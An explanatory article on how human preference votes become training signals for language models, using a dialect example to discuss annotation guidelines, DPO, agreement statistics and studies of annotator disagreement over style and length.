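# Dialect, style and disagreement in the human preference data used to fine-tune language models

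## How a choice between two answers becomes a training signal

A language model that has only learned to predict text makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further, or *fine-tune* it, on examples of the behaviour they want. One common kind of example comes from a person who reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. The prompt, the answers and the mark make up a *preference pair*, and the person, usually a paid contractor or a recruited volunteer, is an *annotator*. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models this way. More recently, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a chat model that Nvidia trained mainly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, partly on newly collected preference data.

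The method assumes that one answer is better and that careful people will mostly pick it. That assumption is reasonable when one answer gets a sum right and the other gets it wrong, but less so when the answers differ only in wording.

Suppose a speaker of African American English (AAE), a dialect with its own consistent grammar, asks a chatbot, "How come my bread don't never rise when it be cold in the kitchen?" Answer A reads, "Yeast works slowly in the cold. Put the dough somewhere warm and give it more time." Answer B reads, "Yeast be working slow in the cold. Put the dough somewhere warm and give it more time." Both are correct and give the same advice, but a person comparing them has to choose which is better.

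Real annotation rules can support either answer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes the full guidelines for a dataset of more than 40,000 pairs. Annotators could mark an answer down for not following the language of the prompt, and could use small grammatical errors to separate two answers that otherwise looked equal. An annotator who grew up with AAE finds no error in B, notices that it follows the user's way of speaking, and picks B. Another reads "be working slow" as broken English, or thinks a chatbot should not imitate its user, and picks A. Each can cite a rule, although the examples for the language rule concern whole languages such as Chinese and Japanese, so annotators have to guess whether it covers dialects. A third annotator thinks the answers are equally good but cannot mark a tie. For that case the guidelines advise a slight preference for the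 shorter answer, which here is A, by one word.

### Dialect, standard variety and style

Linguists use the word *variety* for any type of language, from English as a whole down to the speeches of a single politician. Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024), in *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, classify varieties by what makes them differ. A *dialect* depends on the speaker's background: their region, class, ethnicity or nation. A *register* depends on the situation, which is why one person writes differently to a friend and to a court. The *standard variety* is the one that schools and institutions treat as the norm, such as Standard American English or Modern Standard Arabic. *Style* here means how an answer is expressed (its length, layout, tone and choice of words) rather than what it says.

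Dialect and style can vary separately while the meaning stays put:

| | Plain | With a friendly opening | With a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | Yeast works slowly in the cold. | Good question! Yeast works slowly in the cold. | Cause: yeast works slowly in the cold. |
| AAE | Yeast be working slow in the cold. | Good question! Yeast be working slow in the cold. | Cause: yeast be working slow in the cold. |

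The "be" in the lower row is a regular feature of AAE grammar. It marks a habitual action, as the simple present "works" does in the upper row. A reader who takes it for a mistaken "is" misreads the sentence.

Dialect and style are harder to separate in practice than in a table. Grieve and colleagues point out that language varieties blend into one another, and that even one person's language can count as a dialect. A model that writes in AAE may also write more casually, and an annotator who rejects the result may dislike the dialect, the casualness or both. The recorded choice is the same in each case. Annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference also rated answers on five separate axes, two of which, complexity and verbosity, measure style, but none of which measures dialect as such.

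Some prompts, unlike the bread question, specify which variety of English the answer should use. One sample prompt in the InstructGPT paper is a request to put a sentence into "Standard American English", so the annotator knows what to look for.

### Collecting the choices

The people who make these choices vary widely between projects. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, selecting them partly for how closely their rankings matched the researchers'. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. The InstructGPT paper notes that these annotators did not write the prompts and could misjudge what a user meant. HelpSteer3-Preference drew on more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. In its general-purpose portion, 57% of annotators were in the United States and 17% in the United Kingdom, but the country data do not show whether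 an American annotator speaks AAE. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used 16 people with at least a master's degree and encouraged them to spend ten to fifteen minutes on each pair of long research reports.

Differences in annotators' instructions can also change which answer they choose. The guidelines in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) direct annotators to judge content rather than presentation, so the two bread answers tie. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) picked the answer they would prefer to receive. Under that instruction, an annotator who speaks only Standard American English might honestly prefer A, but that choice is weak evidence of what the person with the cold kitchen wanted.

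The form of the vote also varies. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. Wang and colleagues used six steps, from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Lv and colleagues allowed only a forced choice, because ties in their pilot studies were concentrated in borderline pairs and made those the noisiest part of the data. OpenAI encouraged ties but dropped them before training. For its Llama 3 models, Meta asked annotators to choose one of four strengths of preference and trained only on pairs from the two stronger grades, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, is unusual because it trained on ties. When annotators voted for a tie, "tie" became the chosen output and both versions became rejected ones.

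Most projects collect several votes per pair and boil them down to one label. Lv and colleagues took a majority vote among at least three annotators. Wang and colleagues collected three to five votes, kept the three closest to each other, and discarded the pair if even those three lay more than two points apart. They averaged the survivors and rounded to a whole number. Applied to invented votes on the bread pair, the two procedures give quite different records:

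| Votes | Majority vote | HelpSteer3-Preference procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Two "A slightly better", one "B slightly better" | A preferred | Average −0.33, rounds to 0; not used to train the reward model |
| Three "A slightly better", two "B slightly better" | A preferred | Both votes for B removed; A slightly better |
| Two "A better", one "B slightly better" | A preferred | Pair discarded |

In the middle row, two annotators in five preferred the dialect answer and no trace of them remains in the label.

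Some pairs are never judged by a human. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an openly documented model whose preference data combine AI judgements with a simple heuristic. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks these data down into 125,000 pairs in which a large model's answer automatically beats a small model's, 125,000 pairs judged by an AI, and 10,000 multi-turn pairs. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that Nvidia reused the human-labelled HelpSteer3 data, together with votes from the public comparison site Arena, to train the reward model for a later system.

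### From choices to scores

Training needs numbers, and a vote for A is not yet a number. The usual bridge is the *Bradley–Terry model*. It gives every answer a hidden score and assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

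Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change these probabilities.

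The model allows for disagreement, since an answer with a 73% chance of winning still loses 27% of the time. But the score depends only on the prompt and the answer, not on the annotator. If A wins two thirds of the votes, the model fits a lead of about 0.69, whether every annotator wavers or the same third of annotators firmly prefer B each time. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists this assumption of uniform preferences among the weaknesses of the standard method.

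In the older pipeline, developers train a separate network, the *reward model*, to compute the score. They minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the whole dataset, where $y_w$ is the winning answer and $y_l$ is the losing one. This quantity is small when the winner outscores the loser. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

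### Direct Preference Optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from a known fact about the reinforcement-learning step, which is that its ideal solution has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words: take the starting model's probability for each answer, multiply it up or down according to the score, and rescale so that everything sums to one. The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it very expensive even to estimate. But the equation also runs backwards, giving the score in terms of the probabilities:

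$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. The awkward last term is identical in both, so it cancels. The first term, written for the model in training and as a difference of two logarithms, is

$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

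and it gives a loss that developers can compute from the language model alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x_i, y_i^w) - s_\theta(x_i, y_i^l)\big)$$

- $N$ is the number of preference pairs. Pair number $i$ has the prompt $x_i$, the winning answer $y_i^w$ and the losing answer $y_i^l$, and the loss is an average over all the pairs.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the *policy*, the language model in training, with adjustable weights $\theta$. The expression $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it writes answer $y$ in reply to prompt $x$.
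- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the *reference model*, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly the policy should stay near the reference model. *LLMAdBench* used 0.1.

The quantity $s_\theta$ is an implicit score that measures how much likelier the model has become to write an answer since training began. At the start, both answers score zero, the implied chance that the winner is preferred is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the winner and halves that of the loser, the implied chance rises only to 53% with $\beta = 0.1$. To reach 73%, the ratio between the two probabilities has to grow about 22,000-fold from its starting value. With a small $\beta$, a modest preference can therefore move the model a long way.

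A *gradient step* is a small change to the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. For a single pair, it pushes the log-probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down with equal strength. Both pushes are strong when the model's implicit scores rank the rejected answer above the chosen one, and they weaken as the chosen answer's score rises above the rejected answer's.

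Suppose the label on the bread pair is A. The two answers share nearly all their words, so the push towards A and the push away from B should largely cancel on those words. Most of the remaining effect is on the choice between "works slowly" and "be working slow". The step therefore nudges the model towards the standard variety when a question is asked in AAE. If the label were B, it would nudge the model towards AAE.

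Training does not always make the preferred answer more likely, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, which can widen while both probabilities fall. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) uses the term *likelihood displacement* for cases where the preferred answer becomes less likely even as the loss improves, and notes that this is not always harmful. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) analyses the idealised case, in which an answer gains probability if it wins more often than the model currently implies. On real, finite datasets, both answers often lose probability to answers outside the pair, which no annotator has compared. *DPO-Shift* (2025) identifies similarity in meaning between the chosen and rejected answers as an important cause of this, and two answers that differ only in dialect mean nearly the same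 thing.

### What agreement measures

Nothing in the DPO loss checks whether a label is right. Developers try to check beforehand, by giving the same pairs to several people and counting how often they agree. *Raw agreement* is the share of pairs on which two annotators give the same label. It can flatter them, because two people who nearly always give the same answer will often coincide by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for that:

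$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect if each annotator kept their overall habits but chose at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

Take two imaginary annotators who judge 100 pairs, each with one answer in the standard variety and one in a dialect:

| | Annotator 2 picks standard | Annotator 2 picks dialect | Total |
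|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 picks standard | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| Annotator 1 picks dialect | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 88 of 100 pairs, so $p_o = 0.88$. Each picks the standard answer 90% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance is $p_e = 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. Kappa is therefore $(p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e) = 0.06/0.18$, or about 0.33. At least one annotator prefers the dialect answer on 16 pairs, but both prefer it on only four.

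Kappa also depends on how the analyst codes the votes. Annotation tools often shuffle which answer appears first. If the analyst records the same 100 votes as "first" or "second", each annotator picks "first" about half the time, $p_e$ drops to 0.5, and kappa rises to 0.76. Kappa then no longer reflects the lopsidedness that matters here.

In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how chatbots use remembered preferences, two annotators checked 200 items. One accepted all of them and the other accepted 199. Raw agreement was 99.5%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was zero because they disagreed on the only item that could have shown whether they recognised the same problems.

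A high kappa can also be misleading. Wang and colleagues report 0.89 on a version of the statistic that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, but they calculated it after removing outlying votes and high-disagreement pairs, which they say partly explains the high score.

Agreement does not make a label correct, either. If both annotators know only Standard American English and take habitual "be" for a mistake, they can agree on every pair and be wrong about the grammar each time. Hiring can produce the same effect by selecting people who share the researchers' judgments. OpenAI's soft cutoff for contractors was 75% agreement with the researchers' comparisons. Lv and colleagues required 80% agreement with labels they had written themselves, and paused anyone who later fell below it. They say the aim was a shared reading of the criteria rather than a single taste. Still, a score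 of 70% on such a test does not show whether the candidate was careless or consistently applied a different standard.

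## What it means when annotators disagree

Suppose three annotators judge the bread pair and vote two to one for A. The record shows that they split but not why, and there are at least four possible reasons.

The person who picked B may have made a *slip*, by misreading an answer, clicking the wrong button or choosing on a whim. The task may be *underspecified*, because the guidelines require annotators to follow the language of the prompt but don't cover dialects, so each annotator interprets the rule differently. The B voter may have an *individual taste* for chatbots that talk the way their users do. Or the vote may reflect a *group difference*, where most AAE speakers pick B and most other people pick A, and this panel had only one AAE speaker.

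All four leave the same votes behind. To tell them apart, a developer has to go back to the annotators:

| Cause | Test | Result for the bread pair if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Show the same people the same pair again days later, with their earlier choices hidden | People who picked B often switch to A |
| Underspecified task | Add the missing instruction and ask again | Once they know whether to match the user's dialect, nearly all pick the same answer |
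| Individual taste | Give the same people many more pairs like it | Certain people keep picking the dialect answer, whatever their background |
| Group difference | Compare AAE speakers with other annotators | Most AAE speakers pick B and most others pick A |

Only slips are label noise in the strict sense, meaning labels that the same annotator would change on careful reflection.

The test results can be misleading. An instruction to match the user's dialect would change how people who dislike B rate it without changing what they like, so if the split vanishes, that may only show that annotators follow instructions. With only one AAE speaker on the panel, the tests can't distinguish a personal taste from a group difference. Causes can also combine. If the guidelines don't mention dialect, annotators will probably rely on what they grew up with, and the split will then follow the group until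 someone writes a clearer rule. This combination seems the most likely explanation for the bread pair, though the pair is invented and nobody has run the tests on it.

### Separating the causes statistically

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, express a similar separation as a formula. The label that annotator $i$ gives to item $j$ on occasion $t$ depends on several ingredients:

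$$Y_{ijt} \sim f(\mu_j + \delta_{ij},\ \beta_j,\ \rho_i,\ e_{ijt})$$

- $\mu_j$ is the reading of the item that annotators share, and $\delta_{ij}$ is how far this annotator's own reading consistently departs from it.
- $\beta_j$ is the ambiguity of the item, which makes it hard for everybody.
- $\rho_i$ is the annotator's habit across all items, such as being strict.
- $e_{ijt}$ is whatever was peculiar to the occasion, such as tiredness.

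An annotator's accidental mistakes belong in $e_{ijt}$, and their preferences belong in $\rho_i$ or $\delta_{ij}$. Groups have no separate term, so an analyst who suspects a dialect difference has to split the annotator's terms into a part shared by speakers of the dialect and a personal part.

Chew and colleagues fitted simplified versions of this model to VariErr, a dataset in which four people decided whether one sentence follows from another and explained each decision. Two months later, the same four reviewed all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. If an error is a label that departs from the consensus, errors depended mainly on the item, with a standard deviation (in log-odds) of 0.74 between items and 0.30 between annotators. If an error is a label that its own author later rejected, errors depended mainly on the annotator, with a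 standard deviation of 0.05 between items and 1.19 between annotators. Whether errors seem to come from hard items or particular people therefore depends on how the analyst defines an error. However, four annotators is a very small sample, and judging whether a sentence follows from another is a different task from choosing the better answer.

### What annotators disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for causes of disagreement in two real preference datasets. In MultiPref, four people compared the answers in each of about 10,000 pairs and could call a tie. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five people scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred preferences from the differences between scores.

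Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as *diverging* if its annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless every vote was a tie or a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, far below the 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference, whose makers had first removed outlying votes. Zhang and colleagues instead put back the high-disagreement pairs that the original HelpSteer2 release leaves out.

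They then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%:

| Class | Category | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
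| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | One refusal or another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes, invented facts or broken text in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators split between an answer of 356 words and one of 53. One underspecified prompt was "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a type of database). One answer described the model as a server, and the other showed only a command line, ready for input.

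Dialect is not one of the ten categories, so the table does not show how often it divides annotators. A researcher could file the bread pair under underspecified prompts, aesthetic taste or even errors, depending on how they read "be working slow". Both projects required annotators to be fluent in English, but that requirement does not identify which variety each annotator spoke.

The categories also describe how the answers differ, which is only a clue to why the annotators disagreed. Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes by reading the pairs and did not ask the annotators. If a tired annotator had clicked the wrong necklace answer, the researchers would still have put the pair under length. When three of the researchers sorted 50 new pairs from each dataset, they agreed only moderately, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

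### Asking the same person twice

Preference data rarely includes a direct test for slips, in which annotators judge the same pairs again, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a small one. Ten participants came back after three days and rejudged 75 pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They made the same choice for 51 pairs (68%). They repeated 34 of the 46 choices they had first marked "much better" (74%), but only 17 of the 29 they had marked "slightly better" (59%).

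With only 75 comparisons, the plausible range would be about 57% to 79% if they were all independent. It is probably wider, because comparisons from the same person are not independent. The scale also had a middle option, so some of the failures may have been moves to "about the same" rather than reversals.

Still, slips on this scale could explain a great deal. Suppose that everybody has a settled choice on each pair and votes for it with probability $q$, independently each time, and that nobody votes for a tie. A person then repeats their own vote with probability

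$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

which is 0.68 when $q = 0.8$. The same formula gives the chance that two *different* people agree if they share the settled choice. Two annotators with identical tastes would therefore disagree on about a third of pairs.

People can change their answers without being careless. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of research into surveys and decisions. Respondents often answer when they have no opinion, which survey researchers call a *non-attitude*. They also form opinions on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. An annotator who has never wondered whether a chatbot should write in AAE could easily do either.

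Inconsistent answers do not always cancel out. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from ratings of how harmful a text was, the majority verdict flipped on 18.6% of prompts and the average rating shifted by 13 points out of 100.

### Changing the question

Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, tested whether missing information causes disagreement. For vague questions such as "Is coffee good for you?", they gave some evaluators extra context, such as the user having high blood pressure. Three people judged each pair of responses, and the researchers measured the average share of votes that matched the majority. A two-to-one split scores 67%.

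Without context, agreement was between 66% and 71% for three pairs of models. Context raised it by roughly 3 to 9 points, but only the largest rise was statistically significant. That rise came when the models had also seen the context, so the answers had changed as well as the instructions. With context, human and AI evaluators also cited surface features such as style as their reason 5 to 7 points less often. Missing context seems to cause some disagreement, but most of the disagreement remained when context was added. The added context covered tone, length and choice of language, among other things, but not dialect.

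The form of the question also affects annotators' answers, in one study about as much as changing the annotator did. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, asked 33 graduate students to judge 720 pairs of answers both by scoring each answer on its own and by choosing between the two. Two students judged each pair. A student's scores matched their own direct choice only 60% of the time, or 88% if a tie counts as compatible with either choice. The two students' direct choices matched 59% of the time.

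Few pairs caused serious disagreement in both formats, and Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the task design matters more than the individual pair. But random mistakes would produce the same pattern, because the students would make them on different pairs each time. Ruling that out would have required having the students answer the same question twice in the same format.

Annotators may disagree less when the question is split into parts. In *DMoERM* (2024), annotators who first scored five separate qualities, such as readability and logic, agreed more often on the overall choice.

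### Does the split follow the person or the group?

The four annotators of VariErr differed in their overall labeling habits. If their disagreements were all slips, those habits would look alike in the long run. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reports that one annotator chose "neutral" most often and another chose "contradiction" most often, and that pairwise kappa was only 0.31 to 0.41.

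*Who and What?* (2026), a study of annotators' characteristics and the wording of the texts they label, concludes that individual reactions to particular items may explain more of the variation in labels than the annotators' characteristics do. This is a reason not to treat one AAE speaker as a spokesperson for the rest, though there could still be a strong group difference on pairs that differ only in dialect.

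When researchers have compared groups of annotators on preference pairs, the groups have been experts and the general public. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared trained in-house annotators with outsiders on 209 pairs. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group judged the pair a tie and the other did not.

In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) made the comparison on a larger scale with MultiPref, where two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged every pair. To avoid breaking ties within a group, Jha kept only the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. Experts and crowdworkers still gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs and named opposite winners on 9.2%. Across the whole dataset, the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs.

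Slips alone could produce the 9.2%, even if experts and ordinary people did not differ. If all four annotators had the same settled choice and voted for it 80% of the time, with no ties, the two pairs would oppose each other on 11% of the items where each pair was unanimous. A better test would split the four votes into two pairs at random and check whether experts and crowd oppose each other more often than the random pairs do. Jha found that three AI judges all sided with the crowd more often than with the experts, which suggests there may be a real difference.

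Jha also ranked the six models in the dataset, once by the experts' votes and once by the crowd's. The two rankings were identical even though so many individual verdicts had changed, partly because gains and losses offset each other in a model's win rate. If a model loses five wins in every hundred comparisons and gains four when the crowd replaces the experts, its win rate falls by one point. In the real data, the switch changed the six win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points.

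The ranking also stayed the same because of the spacing between models and some luck. The gaps between neighbouring models were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 2.5 and 0.8 points. The closest two had a 38% chance of changing places, but did not. When Jha resampled the pairs, at least one model changed rank in 28% of trials. If ten models were spread evenly over the same range, the probability of a change would be 86%, assuming that the shifts are independent and roughly normally distributed.

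A stable ranking is therefore poor evidence that the individual labels are sound, and DPO trains on the individual labels.

### Preferring one answer and accepting another

A vote for A doesn't record whether the annotator also found B acceptable. On the bread question, all three annotators might prefer the standard answer and still think the AAE answer is perfectly good. The label would be unanimous, and DPO would treat the AAE answer as the rejected one.

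In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked about acceptability directly. Twenty Malaysian participants read questions on local matters, each with three answers, and marked every answer as acceptable or not. One of the paper's examples is the year of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

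Participants accepted more than one answer in 70% of their judgements, where a forced choice would have allowed only one. On 85 of 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each accepted by a majority of the three people who read them.

Participants accepted 65% of all the answers. If those acceptances had fallen at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved answers, so the 79% the study found is less striking than it looks. The study is good evidence that people find several answers acceptable when the form lets them say so, but weaker evidence that they agree on which ones.

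Finding both answers acceptable is also different from voting for a tie. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) describe a tie as indifference, meaning that the annotator values both answers equally. An annotator who strongly prefers A would not vote for a tie, but can still have no objection to B.

### Reliable labels can measure the wrong thing

A measurement is *reliable* if repeating it gives the same result, and *valid* if it captures what it is supposed to capture. An annotator who takes habitual "be" for a grammatical mistake will pick A every time. That choice is reliable, but it is not a valid measure of which answer better serves the person who asked about bread.

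Ghafouri and colleagues give a similar example with the word "helpful". One annotator takes it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. Each could give the same ratings if retested, even though the three are answering different questions. If they disagreed because they held different values, a developer might train a model to suit each of them, but here it is better to fix the question. Finding such cases requires interviewing annotators about how they read the criteria, or checking statistically whether an item works the same way in different groups.

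### Mostly error or mostly information?

The case that disagreement is mainly error rests on the retest, in which people agreed with their own earlier choices 68% of the time. *DMoERM* puts the usual rate of agreement in preference data at 60–75%. If people agree with themselves no more often than they agree with each other, differences in taste can explain little of the disagreement. But the two figures come from different tasks, and the retest involved only ten people.

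The case that disagreement is mainly information assumes that annotators usually give their best judgement and that several labels can be right at once. Barbara Plank makes this assumption in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), where she proposed the term *human label variation*. The share of disagreements caused by annotators' slips is unknown. Xu and colleagues cite *Diverging Preferences* for the claim that pure annotation error explains fewer than a quarter of the disagreements, but the "errors" in that paper's taxonomy are mistakes in the models' answers. Xu and colleagues also concede that annotator error is hard to separate from genuine variation.

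VariErr provides better evidence because its annotators reviewed their own work. Using fitted models, Chew and colleagues estimate that a typical annotator departed from the consensus about 18% of the time but later rejected only about 7% of their own labels. The 7% figure is very uncertain, with a range of 2% to 21%, and approving an old explanation is easier than making the same choice from scratch. Even so, these estimates suggest that people stand by many of the labels that a majority vote would overrule.

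Both cases can occur in the same set of votes. Suppose one annotator in ten speaks AAE, and the AAE speakers' settled choice on the bread pair is B while everyone else's is A. If all annotators vote for their settled choice 80% of the time, B gets 26% of the votes, with 18 points from people who meant A and 8 from AAE speakers who meant B. A developer who dismisses every B vote as a mistake will be right for about 69% of them, but will also discard the preference of every AAE speaker in the pool.

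## Style: shared biases and individual tastes

Annotators' preferences about style can be shared or divided. A *shared bias* is a preference that most annotators have in common, such as for longer answers regardless of what the extra words add. *Divided taste* means that annotators have opposing preferences, with some favouring long answers and others short ones. Divided taste shows up as disagreement in the votes. But if every annotator has the same bias, the votes agree and the labels look sound, even when the bias has nothing to do with how useful the answers are.

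Imagine 100 pairs in which both answers are equally accurate but one is longer. Two annotators with a shared bias each pick the longer answer 90% of the time, independently of each other:

| Shared bias | Annotator 2 picks longer | Annotator 2 picks shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 picks longer | 81 | 9 |
| Annotator 1 picks shorter | 9 | 1 |

They agree on 82 pairs. Now suppose that the second annotator picks the *shorter* answer 90% of the time:

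| Divided taste | Annotator 2 picks longer | Annotator 2 picks shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 picks longer | 9 | 81 |
| Annotator 1 picks shorter | 1 | 9 |

Agreement falls to 18 pairs. Kappa depends on how the analyst codes the votes, as it did in the earlier table of standard and dialect answers. If the votes are coded as "first" or "second", kappa is 0.64 for the shared bias and −0.64 for the divided taste, so a developer would investigate the negative figure and probably accept the positive one. If they are coded as "longer" or "shorter", kappa is 0 in both cases.

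A simpler figure, the longer answer's 90% share of the votes, does reveal the shared bias, but only if someone thinks to calculate it. The shared bias also matters more for training than the individual tastes do. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the first table gives the longer answer a lead of about 2.2, while in the second table the two tastes cancel and the lead is zero.

Even a 90% share does not prove a bias. Longer answers often contain more, and annotators may be rewarding the content.

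### Agreement on style and on content

If tastes in style are divided, people should agree less about style than about content. Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation*, found this pattern with three annotators. Each item had a sample of an author's writing, a request, and two AI-written responses, one based on the author's style and one not. The same annotators judged a smaller set a month later.

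| Question | Agreement, 396 items | Agreement a month later, 129 items |
|---|---|---|
| Which response covers the requested content better? | 0.779 | 0.736 |
| Which better reflects the author's style? | 0.641 | 0.615 |
| Which would you use to develop your own answer? | 0.400 | 0.385 |

These ratios are not corrected for chance, and the content question had four options where the others had five, so chance agreement probably raised its ratio slightly more. A bigger problem is that annotators mostly answered "both". When the researchers looked for clear choices to compare with automatic measures of style, they found only 91, 35 and 43 from the three annotators, out of 396 items each. Much of the agreement was therefore that the two responses were alike.

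Other studies also find that annotators agree more on content than on style. *Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer* (2022) covers four surveys on sentences that a system had rewritten to change their formality. Annotators agreed most on content, then on fluency, and least on style. *Perceptually Aligned Evaluation of Style Transfer* (2026) concerns perceptual style rather than writing, but its agreement figures do correct for chance. Kappa was 0.663 for content and 0.547 for style in a controlled comparison, and 0.515 and 0.389 in a harder one.

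All three studies asked whether a result matched a target style. An annotator can recognise a style and still dislike it, so the lower agreement suggests that style is harder to judge rather than that tastes differ. Jangra and colleagues' third question comes closest to taste and had the lowest agreement, but its options included combining the two responses or using neither.

### Length, lists and jargon

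Length was the most common source of disagreement in the two preference datasets described earlier. To find out whether people like length itself, researchers need pairs that differ in little else. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built such pairs with OpenAI's GPT-4o in three steps:

1. GPT-4o answers a question.
2. It rewrites the answer to add a feature, for example by making it longer and changing nothing else.
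3. It rewrites the new version to take the feature out again.

People then compare the second version with the third. The researchers exclude the first version because rewriting leaves traces of its own, which both other versions contain. In one of the paper's examples of jargon, a remark that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure becomes a claim that physical activity "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis".

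The questions for length, lists and jargon came from the Arena site, with 100 pairs per feature. Three fluent English speakers in the United States or the United Kingdom judged each pair and could call a tie. The researchers also ran four reward models on the pairs, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data.

| Feature added | Human majority chose the version with it | Reward models chose the version with it | Pairs with a unanimous human vote |
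|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | about 90% | 89.5% | 42% |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | 16% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | 32% |

People seem to share a preference for lists, though whether this is a bias depends on whether the lists help readers. More surprisingly, people usually rejected the longer version, even though annotators are often criticized for rewarding length. However, the extra words here were padding, while a longer answer in ordinary preference data may also say more.

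The last column is calculated from the agreement rates that Bharadwaj and colleagues published, which leave out ties and three-way splits. A unanimous vote scores 1 and a two-to-one vote scores two thirds, so the rate cannot fall below 67%. The rate for length is 71.9%, which means that only 14 of 89 pairs (16%) had a unanimous vote. Three people tossing coins would be unanimous 25% of the time. Some of the two-to-one votes probably include a vote for a tie, which makes unanimity rarer, but the pattern still looks more like divided taste, or a series of close calls, than a bias everyone shares.

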